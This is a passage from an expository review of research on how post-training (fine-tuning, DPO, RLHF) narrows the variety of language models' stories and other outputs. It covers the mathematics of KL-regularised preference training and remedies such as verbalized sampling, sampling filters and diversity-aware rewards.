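| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.73 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.276 | 0.72 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
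| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 0.29–0.40 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

The two main routes differ much less on creative writing. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing on both, and DPO removed only another 6 to 9 points of the base model's variety. The Instruct model's large average loss at DPO comes from other tasks, such as news summaries, where variety on one dataset fell 53 points at that stage.

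The stories became closer in meaning while their wording became more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished models use different words to express the same content. That probably explains part of the change, but the measure of wording pools the word sequences from all 16 stories, so repetition within one story lowers the score just as similarity between two stories does. Base models often repeat themselves, especially at the low temperature of 0.6 that the study used. At its recommended setting, with a temperature of 1.0, the base model scored 0.36 for wording instead of 0.23. Some of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 may therefore come from less repetition within stories.

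Temperature does not explain the loss of variety in meaning, since the base model's embedding distance was even slightly higher at its recommended setting (0.588). Reasoning before writing does not explain it either. When Karouzos and colleagues made the final Think model skip its reasoning, the embedding distance between its stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's.

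A 97% preference rate over the base model is a big improvement, at least to a model judge, and almost all of it had arrived by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The later stages removed 17% of the remaining variety on the Think route and 27% on the Instruct route. It is hard to tell how much they improved the stories for readers, because the score had almost no room left to rise. Comparing stories from before and after DPO directly would be more informative.

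RL-Zero kept all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. None of its rewards was for creative writing, so reinforcement learning seems to have left the model's stories mostly unchanged. The 93% in the first table is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. A reward that favoured certain kinds of story might reduce variety considerably.

The study also has no human baseline. People have written stories for many of the forum's prompts, and measuring those would have given some idea of whether 0.54 is a natural amount of variety or a sign that the base model's stories stray from the prompt.

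### Was the lost variety only bad writing?

Some of the base model's variety comes from rambling or off-topic stories, whose embeddings differ widely. If training removed only these stories, readers would lose nothing. Karouzos and colleagues associate the view that the apparent collapse is just quality control with Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024).

They tested it on six tasks with checkable answers. For each model, they calculated the average distance between all 16 answers to a problem, and between the correct answers alone. If only the first distance falls, training has removed errors, but if both fall, the correct answers have also become more alike.

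The results differ most between HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and IFEval, which asks for text that meets conditions such as a word limit. On HumanEval, the distance between all answers fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the final Instruct model. Among correct programs it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work. On IFEval, the distance fell from 0.349 to 0.154 among all answers and from 0.333 to 0.155 among correct ones, so the loss of variety was nearly as large when incorrect answers were excluded.

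Karouzos and colleagues put the share of the loss of variety that remains when only correct answers are compared at 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a second programming test, and under 10% for HumanEval. The individual percentages are less reliable than the spread between them. For example, the averages in the paper's own tables imply about 65% for MBPP, not 38%. The calculation also needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so with a weak base model it mostly covers problems that are easy for that model. Those problems may also have fewer ways to answer, in which case the method would understate how varied the base model's correct answers were.

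The same calculation is impossible for stories because they have no answer key. A judge could set a minimum standard, but the result would then depend on the judge's taste. If the judge disliked stories without a resolution, all of them would count as errors, and their disappearance would look like quality control. A narrower filter could leave matters of taste alone and remove only stories that are unfinished, incoherent or unrelated to the prompt. Nearly everyone recognizes these as failures, although somebody would still have to decide when an experimental story is incoherent.

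Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, chose to combine quality and variety in one score. For each pair of stories, they multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1:

quality of story A × quality of story B × (1 − similarity)

GPT-4.1 mini rated both the quality and the similarity of the stories, which were written in response to 100 prompts from the same Reddit forum. The models were versions of Llama and Tülu with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Preference-trained models scored higher on this measure than both base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone. For some purposes, this result rebuts the idea that preference training reduces variety. For example, someone who asks for 32 story ideas and wants as many usable, distinct ones as possible may well do better with the preference-trained model.

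But the formula weights quality heavily. It multiplies by quality twice, so doubling quality would make up for a fourfold loss of difference between the stories. If a base model's stories rate 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for similarity, a pair of them scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07. If training raises quality to 0.8 and similarity to 0.6, the score more than triples, to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.26, although the stories are half as different from one another.

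Before the adjustment for quality, the judge rated the preference-trained models' stories as much more alike. Shypula and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, for which 0.8 counts as large. Unadjusted variety fell by 2.6 from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, and by 2.4 from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. The second step also raised the adjusted score by 1.5. In these models, preference training seems to have made stories considerably more alike even after fine-tuning had reduced their variety, which makes the small losses at DPO in OLMo 3's stories look less typical.

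For programs, Shypula and colleagues could separate the effect of preference training on variety from its effect on validity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, called a program valid if it ran without errors, and counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones, but they still produced more distinct valid programs overall because many more of their programs ran. The paper has no such comparison for stories of equal quality, which would matter most to a reader who sees only the good ones.

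### Fine-tuning moves towards the variety of its examples

Skobelev and colleagues argue that learning by imitation, as models do in supervised fine-tuning, has no built-in tendency to make them repetitive, even if it caused most of the loss of variety in OLMo 3. They compare a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers to a prompt match, with the same chance for the people whose answers it learns to imitate. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as those people. A higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means too much variety.

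Errors in learning can make a model too repetitive or too varied. Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B, so two people agree 50% of the time. Training on small samples might produce one model that gives A 70% of the time and another that gives B 70% of the time. Their errors cancel out on average, but two answers from the same model match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so each model is too repetitive. Now suppose 90% of people choose A, so two people agree 82% of the time. A model that has only partly learned this and gives A 60% of the time is too varied, because two of its answers match only 52% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on two artificial languages and found errors in both directions.

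They then trained four chat models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Before this training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same group, for three of the models. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but a small amount of training moved it away, to a ratio as high as 2.2 on one survey. After roughly 3,000 example answers, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. The models' answers also moved closer to people's actual answers, so the training did more than add the right amount of randomness.

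In one experiment, two models wrote computer programs that varied more in structure than people's, and two wrote programs that varied less. Training on programs written by people moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

These results are compatible with the losses in OLMo 3. The survey models imitated thousands of people and approached people's variety. More data helps only if it is as varied as the answers one wants, so OLMo 3's Think model, which imitated two language models, should approach the variety of those two models, however many millions of examples it saw.

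Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If p is the distribution of answers in the target population, q is the model's distribution, and C is the collision probability, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The right-hand side contains the same kind of divergence as the KL penalty, but here it measures how far the model is from the target. A divergence of 0.01 guarantees that the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. As the model gets closer to the target, its variety must also get closer to the target's.

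This guarantee is strong for a multiple-choice answer but very weak for a story. The divergence adds up over every token (a small piece of text that the model predicts), and once the total reaches 1, the formula allows any gap. To keep the total below 1 in a story of 1,000 tokens, the average divergence per token would have to stay below 0.001. Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories, and they note that the formula is uninformative even for their programs. The result also applies only to imitation. Preference training aims for high-scoring answers instead, so its target may be narrower than human writing for mathematical reasons that more data would not remove.

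### Can the model still write differently when asked?

These measurements come from prompts that leave the kind of answer open. A model that favours one kind by default might still be able to produce others on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability steerability, and in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* they test whether training damages it.

One study used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as putting the individual or the group first. In each run, the researchers trained a model to favour one of the two values. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on one. At intervals, they asked the model new questions, once with no guidance and once with an explicit instruction to answer according to one of the values.

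With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all unguided questions, as intended. But with further training they became worse at following instructions to take the other side, and eventually they often chose the trained side whichever value the prompt named. DPO and RLHF had both effects too, and steerability under these methods fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. Since every method reduced steerability, the loss seems to come more from training heavily toward one side than from any particular algorithm.

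The models lost variety later in training when they wrote free answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Some could still argue for the opposing side after they had stopped selecting it, though this ability also declined with more training.

The models had mostly lost the ability to tell which answer expressed which value. When Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking which of two answers expressed a given value, performance fell at about the same rate as steerability. When they then trained the Llama model on this recognition task alone, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the model largely kept its trained default. Some of the recovery may have come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Still, its speed suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing answers hard to elicit without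 erasing what the model had learned about them.

The researchers deliberately made every training example in this experiment favour the same side, except in some RLHF runs where they reversed the preference on 25% or 45% of the questions. Real post-training mixes many aims, and its pressure on stories is presumably weaker and less consistent. A closer test for creative writing would train a model to prefer hopeful endings and then ask it for a bleak one.

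## Why does training on preferences concentrate output?

Preference training can narrow what a model writes even when judges vote carefully and the training works perfectly. When the KL penalty is weak, the exact solution of the RLHF objective puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring kinds of answer, even if they score only slightly higher than the rest.

### The exact solution

Dividing the RLHF objective by β doesn't change which model is best, so the quantity to maximize is the average, over the stories that the trained model π writes, of

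r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

Now define a new distribution over stories:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible stories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the average gives log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

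DPO has the same solution. Solving the formula for the reward gives β × log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, and DPO uses the first term in place of a reward.

Nobody can compute Z, because there are too many possible stories, but it cancels when we compare two of them:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

After training, the ratio of A's probability to B's depends only on that ratio before training and on the difference between their rewards divided by β.

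### How a small majority takes over

Suppose judges prefer a plain style to an ornate one 60% of the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the vote into a reward gap of log(60/40), or 0.405. If β is 1, the plain style becomes exp(0.405) = 1.5 times as likely as the ornate one, so the output splits 60/40, like the votes. If β is 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, so the plain style becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely, and the model uses it in 98% of its stories.

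In general, the training raises the odds in the vote to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the model would write in the majority's preferred style.

| Judges' votes | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The same arithmetic applies to every feature that affects the reward, so plots and characters can narrow along with style. Suppose votes split 60/40 on each of ten independent features, such as a hopeful ending or a first-person narrator, and each feature contributes separately to the score. At β = 1, only 0.6% of stories would have the majority's choice on all ten. At β = 0.1, 84% would. A compromise that scored slightly above both styles would displace them in the same way.

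The values of β in the table assume that the reward gaps match the votes. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reward model that exaggerates its gaps makes the output more concentrated. Reward models could easily exaggerate when each pair has only one vote, because a single vote sets no limit on the gap. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that β can compensate for a poorly calibrated reward model, so a value other than 1 isn't necessarily a mistake.

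### Preference collapse and an early remedy

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their simplest example, the vote splits 51/49 and there is no KL penalty, so the best solution is to give the majority's answer every time.

Their main concern, however, was the reference model's influence. If judges prefer the ornate style 60/40 but the reference model uses it 1% of the time, the trained model would use it only 1.5% of the time, even at β = 1.

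To see whether such imbalances occur in practice, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from each of two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They acknowledge that differences in length may be the cause. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long story is usually far less probable than a short one, even if the model regularly writes stories of both lengths. An imbalance between two particular texts is therefore weak evidence that the model neglects a style or an opinion.

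Preference matching, a proposed remedy, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards the model for improbable answers. The model's optimal output probabilities are then proportional to exp(r(y)), so if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model produces them in a 60/40 ratio, regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

The first version failed on real text because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and without the reference model little stops the trained model from producing them. One answer from Llama repeated the word "thank" dozens of times. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the bonus to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. In the Llama experiment at β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match.

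But in every setting Xiao and colleagues tried, the restricted version had lower entropy, their measure of diversity, than standard RLHF. They suggest that it concentrates on answers above the probability threshold. Matching the votes on pairs of answers evidently doesn't guarantee more varied writing.

### When the best solution has little variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. The paper starts from the same formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities and considers what happens when the answers have equal rewards or equal reference probabilities.

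If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose that model sets nine stories in a lighthouse for every one in a mine, and the reward model scores both settings equally. A perfectly trained model would keep the nine-to-one ratio. Lowering β would not change this, because the reward gap is zero. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible answers. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another with the same reward before training was still 15 times as likely afterwards.

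If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a small difference in reward can make the trained model strongly favor one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, an answer that scores just 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the trained model gives more often. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer earns 0.75 and another earns 1.0, but the reference model gives the lower-scoring answer almost seven times as often. The two are equally likely after training only if β is about 0.13. With a smaller β the higher-scoring answer is more likely, and with a larger β the lower-scoring one is. Other pairs would generally need a different β, so no single value can keep a large set of good stories equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues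 therefore propose adjusting the rewards instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues also challenge a popular explanation that blames the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and RLHF usually computes it by averaging over the trained model's own answers. Textbooks call this direction "mode-seeking" because a very simple model fitted this way to a distribution with two peaks tends to cover only one. They show that a flexible model can cover both peaks with either direction. Output concentrates because the distribution RLHF aims for often has only one high peak. Reversing the penalty's direction changes the best solution, but it still doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

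*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Output can still be concentrated, because that probability can be too small to matter to a reader. With a 70/30 vote and a β of 0.1, the minority style has a probability of about 0.02%, so someone who asked for 50 stories would have a 1% chance of seeing it even once.

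### A preference for familiar text

Judges may prefer a familiar story to an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

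r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and its probability under a base model is a proxy for its familiarity. If α is positive, a more familiar answer scores higher than an equally good but less familiar one.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. The more probable answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful, with an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

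An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer had odds of 1.42 to 1.47 of getting the higher rating, so it would get it about 59% of the time instead of half. Training amplifies this modest bias as it does any other reward gap. At β = 0.1, odds of 1.42 become 1.42¹⁰, so training would multiply the more typical answer's probability relative to the other's by about 33.

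These figures may overstate the effect of familiarity. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and a base model also assigns higher probability to clear, idiomatic writing. The regression controlled for correctness but not for length or layout, either of which might affect both the ratings and the probabilities. The pairs also weren't chosen to be creative writing. Readers rarely object to standard phrasing in a factual answer but may object to a cliché in a story, so the bias could be weaker or even reversed for fiction.

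In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This test covers more data but is weaker evidence of bias, because it didn't match the answers for quality. In one dataset, the votes came from GPT-4, not people.

### From familiarity to repetition

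Putting the typicality bonus into the formula for the best solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so their probabilities are proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose α is twice β, so the power is 3, and the reference model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become 78%, 17% and 5% when rescaled to add up to 1. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

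A slight favourite can gain much more when it has many small rivals. If the reference model gives one answer 4% of the time and 96 others 1% of the time each, raising these probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases the favourite's share to 40%. This sharpening might help explain why lighthouses dominate OLMo's stories despite being rare in its post-training data. But Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure how often the reference model chose a lighthouse, so we don't know whether it was already the favourite.

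Sharpening also favours formulaic writing, because the power applies to each text separately. Suppose half the jokes a model tells are puns, drawn evenly from a set of 10, and half are anecdotes, drawn evenly from a set of 50. Each pun has a probability of 5% and each anecdote 1%. With a power of 3, puns would make up 96% of the output, even though all the jokes were equally good.

The power of 3 is only an illustration, and the published α doesn't directly give the size of the effect on stories. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for one-token answers but only about 1.01 for stories that are all 500 tokens long. Even a power of 1.01 can matter, because the log-probabilities of two long stories can differ by hundreds.

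The derivation also uses the base model's probabilities both to represent familiarity and as the reference model in RLHF, but the reference model is usually a fine-tuned one. In that case, typicality bias would pull the trained model towards the outputs most probable under the base model, which may differ from those most probable under the fine-tuned model.

If the bias is real, collecting more votes won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a preference that judges share. Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding the problem after training by asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities.

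### How training can overshoot

Actual training may not reach the best solution, which is where it would end if it ran perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to randomly produce either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. In theory, the model should have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, all but one of the standard training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most cases that answer was 1, which the model had produced more often before training.

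Something in the training process seems to have pushed the model towards a single answer. If the starting model had written 1 nearly every time, an output of all 1s would be close to the best solution, but that can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible reason. The model learns from the answers it produces, so it gets more practice at the ones it already gives often. For a simplified model that learns by small, continuous steps to maximize the average reward, they derive the equation

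d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model uses one good ending 40% of the time, another good ending 20% of the time, and a bad ending the other 40%. The good endings earn 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each good ending has an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is then 0.16 − 0.08, which is positive, so the more common good ending becomes more common relative to the other, even though the two are equally good.

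Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their equation supports this only under some conditions. If all the endings earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. In the example, the push also weakens as the bad ending disappears. More importantly, they derived the equation without a KL penalty. They say the result doesn't depend on such penalties, but adding one changes the objective so that the best solution keeps equally good answers in their original ratio. The equation is more convincing as an account of early training, or of cases where the penalty is too weak to correct the drift before training stops.

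Their experiments support the basic effect, though none involved prose. In a simulated grid with four equally rewarding regions, a common reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one. They also tested molecule design and problems with several valid hypotheses.

### Which cause is at work in stories?

The formula for the best solution helps separate these explanations. Narrow synthetic data affects the reference model. If two kinds of story earn equal rewards, preference training should keep whatever imbalance the data created. This fits OLMo 3, whose stories lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and only a little more during DPO. But it doesn't explain why Shypula and colleagues found a large further loss at the preference stage in other models. Neither study varied the vote split or β, so neither can show whether majority amplification was responsible.

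A reward model's biases can concentrate output through the reward. *Verbalized Sampling* mentions that reward models can favour certain lengths and styles. If long stories with headings earned an extra 0.2 points, training with a β of 0.1 would multiply their odds relative to other stories by about seven. The output would become more alike even if judges were evenly divided about the stories themselves. Researchers could check for this by comparing only stories of similar length and layout. Any remaining loss of variety would need another explanation.

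Repeating the training from the same starting model would help to identify drift. The best solution is the same every time, so if runs settle on different favourites, at least some must have departed from it. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because drift also tends to favour whatever was most common at the start.

In the closest existing test on creative text, output narrowed much less than one might expect from the formulas. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat conversations, then tested it on creative questions. Under two standard reinforcement learning methods, variety in meaning fell by about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.192 and 0.193. Variety in wording rose, and the average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, a change within the margin of error. The effect may have been small because the starting model's output was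 already narrow, or because training stopped well short of the best solution.

None of these papers tests majority amplification directly on stories. Researchers could take two styles that a reference model writes equally often, collect enough votes to establish a 60/40 preference for one, and train copies of the model with different values of β. If majority amplification occurs as predicted, the preferred style's share will rise from 60% at β = 1 to 98% at β = 0.1. To test typicality bias, researchers could ask judges to choose between familiar and unusual stories that other readers have rated equally good. If judges chose the unusual stories at least half the time, typicality bias would be a poor explanation for the recurring lighthouses.

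## What restores variety, and what does it cost in quality?

A model can produce variety by stringing random words together, but readers need stories that are both different and worth reading. Researchers have tried to produce such stories by changing the prompt, the way a model picks its next word, the reward during training, and the training examples. Most of these remedies raise an automatic measure of variety, but few of the studies asked readers whether they could see a difference.

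### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, recommend a version they call verbalized sampling. The model has a standing instruction to write five possible responses to every request, with a probability for each. The instruction is also to draw them at random, either from everything the model might write or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. A user who then asks for "a short story about a bear" gets five stories.

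The method assumes that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to whatever request it receives. If asked for a joke about coffee, the model gives one well-worn joke, but if asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it should give a varied set that resembles the mix in the pretraining data. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset.

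In one test, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests all produced stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star in the universe going out, and one about a DJ who collapses during a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the average distance between embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as with direct requests. The basic version of the prompt somewhat lowered quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop was smaller for larger models, which also gained more variety.

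Verbalized sampling restored much of the variety that training had removed from one model's poems. With direct requests to a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the average distance between poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the distance after DPO was about 30%.

But asking for probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers. Its score is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total that a set of that size could reach. On 92 open-ended requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke", 50 answers from GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list and 7.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 10.0%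 and 9.1%. A version of the list prompt that included probabilities scored between the two for both models. The test covers only two older models and uses a reward model to rate quality, but its results are no reason to prefer the more elaborate prompt.

Asking for a list of answers also lowers quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from 18 models, either one at a time or in a list. A model picked at random gave 13.7 distinct answers one at a time and 27.8 in a list, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers late in a list were worse than early ones. On the 92 requests, listed answers were also only about a third as long, which matters more for stories than for jokes.

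Another approach is to reword a request for a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of requests like "Write a metaphor about time" across 12 topics. One began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." With this prompt, the effective rank of the pooled answers, which measures how many directions their embeddings spread in, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model sorted the answers by main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant. More varied vocabulary and sentence structure could account for much of the change in the embeddings.

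The count may miss some new ideas because the language model couldn't assign a main idea to 39–45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% for the plain request. Some of these may be too original for the labels, and others may be muddled. Even among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

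Prompting also has limits for whole stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models for stories that began "Once upon a time". A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels as a measure of variety. Asking for several different stories in one conversation raised this average, but the post-trained models still scored well below their base models.

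### Changing how the model picks words

The temperature setting controls how random each choice of token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a story has reached "The old woman lived in a". The model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 93% and three good alternatives, such as "windmill", 2% each. The last 1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.2, the good alternatives rise from 6% to 10% in total, but the nonsense tokens rise from 1% to 12%. At 1.5, the good alternatives fall back to 7% and the nonsense tokens reach 65% in total, although each one is still very unlikely.

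The errors also accumulate. Over ten such choices, the chance of avoiding nonsense altogether falls from 90% at a temperature of 1 to 27% at 1.2.

A filter that kept only the top four tokens would solve the problem in this example, but real models don't rank every good token above every bad one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking the beginning of an answer and trying many possible next tokens. The model completed each version, and another model judged whether the result was valid. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. A strict filter therefore discards many good continuations, while a loose one admits bad ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

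The researchers then built an ideal filter that admitted only tokens known to lead to valid text, and used it for just two tokens. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard filter, top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and 0.25 for sampling with no filter. They had tuned these methods for the most variety possible while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. The results varied widely around these averages but suggest that models contain good alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. The ideal filter is a diagnostic tool because it requires a judge to test the options in advance.

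Even a perfect ranking of tokens would not restore variety if their probabilities were too uneven. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for random digits, where every digit is equally valid, and found that a few sequences were far more likely than the rest. They also proved a limit on how much variety temperature can restore, using the simplifying assumption that each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by a constant factor. If nearly all the output must be valid, each step with a real choice preserves at most about half of the possible variety, so at most about a thousandth remains after ten such steps.

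Jiang and colleagues originally called for changes to training because models' answers remained very similar when tested with another filter, min-p, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p is a poor test of remedies that leave the model unchanged. A reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers collected found that min-p had no advantage over standard sampling in quality or variety.

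### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary preference training does not reward a story for differing from others. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training affects fiction, describes a 2025 method from Chung and colleagues that adds deviation terms to DPO, so that a preferred story counts for more in training if it differs from other stories written for the same prompt.

A related method, DivPO, changes which stories go into the preference pairs. For example, a model might write seven good stories and three poor ones, with six of the good ones set in a lighthouse. DivPO would choose the good story set elsewhere as the preferred answer and pair it with a common type of poor story. DPO then makes the unusual good story more likely.

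DARLING multiplies a quality score by a variety score during reinforcement learning. A story about a lighthouse that scores 0.9 for quality but 0.2 for variety would receive a reward of 0.18, while one about a mine that scores 0.7 and 0.6 would receive 0.42. An unusual story receives almost no reward if its quality is near zero. But a somewhat worse story can receive more than a better one if it is more unusual, so the method explicitly trades quality against variety.

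MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues derived from the formula for the best solution, corrects for the reference model's favourites. It picks a good story z that the reference model writes often, and gives every other good story y the reward

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

If the reference model writes the lighthouse story nine times as often as an equally good mine story, and β is 0.1, the mine story gets an extra reward of 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22. The best solution then gives both stories the same probability. When there are no good stories, the trained model stays close to the reference model.

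GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Long fiction could be harder because small differences in wording add up over a whole story. At a β of 0.1, a difference of 200 between two stories' log-probabilities would add 20 points to the less probable story's reward, and the stories with the strangest wording would gain the most. The result would depend heavily on how reliably the reward model identified good stories. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a setting that appears in more of the good texts would still be more common.

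*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains one model to play several numbered roles. The model receives the same request six times, each time with a different role instruction such as "You are role 3", and writes one answer per role. A reward model first checks whether each answer meets a minimum standard based on five answers from the starting model. An answer that passes earns a bonus based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. Using the nearest answer prevents one outlier from earning a bonus for the whole group. Answers also earn a separate reward for quality and lose points for excessive length or for switching languages.

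The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests that the paper counts as creative writing. The benchmark's quality score is based on a reward model. The researchers trained the DARLING and DivPO versions themselves.

| Training | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: starting model | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| Without reasoning: DARLING | 0.281 | 5.24 |
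| Without reasoning: DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 |
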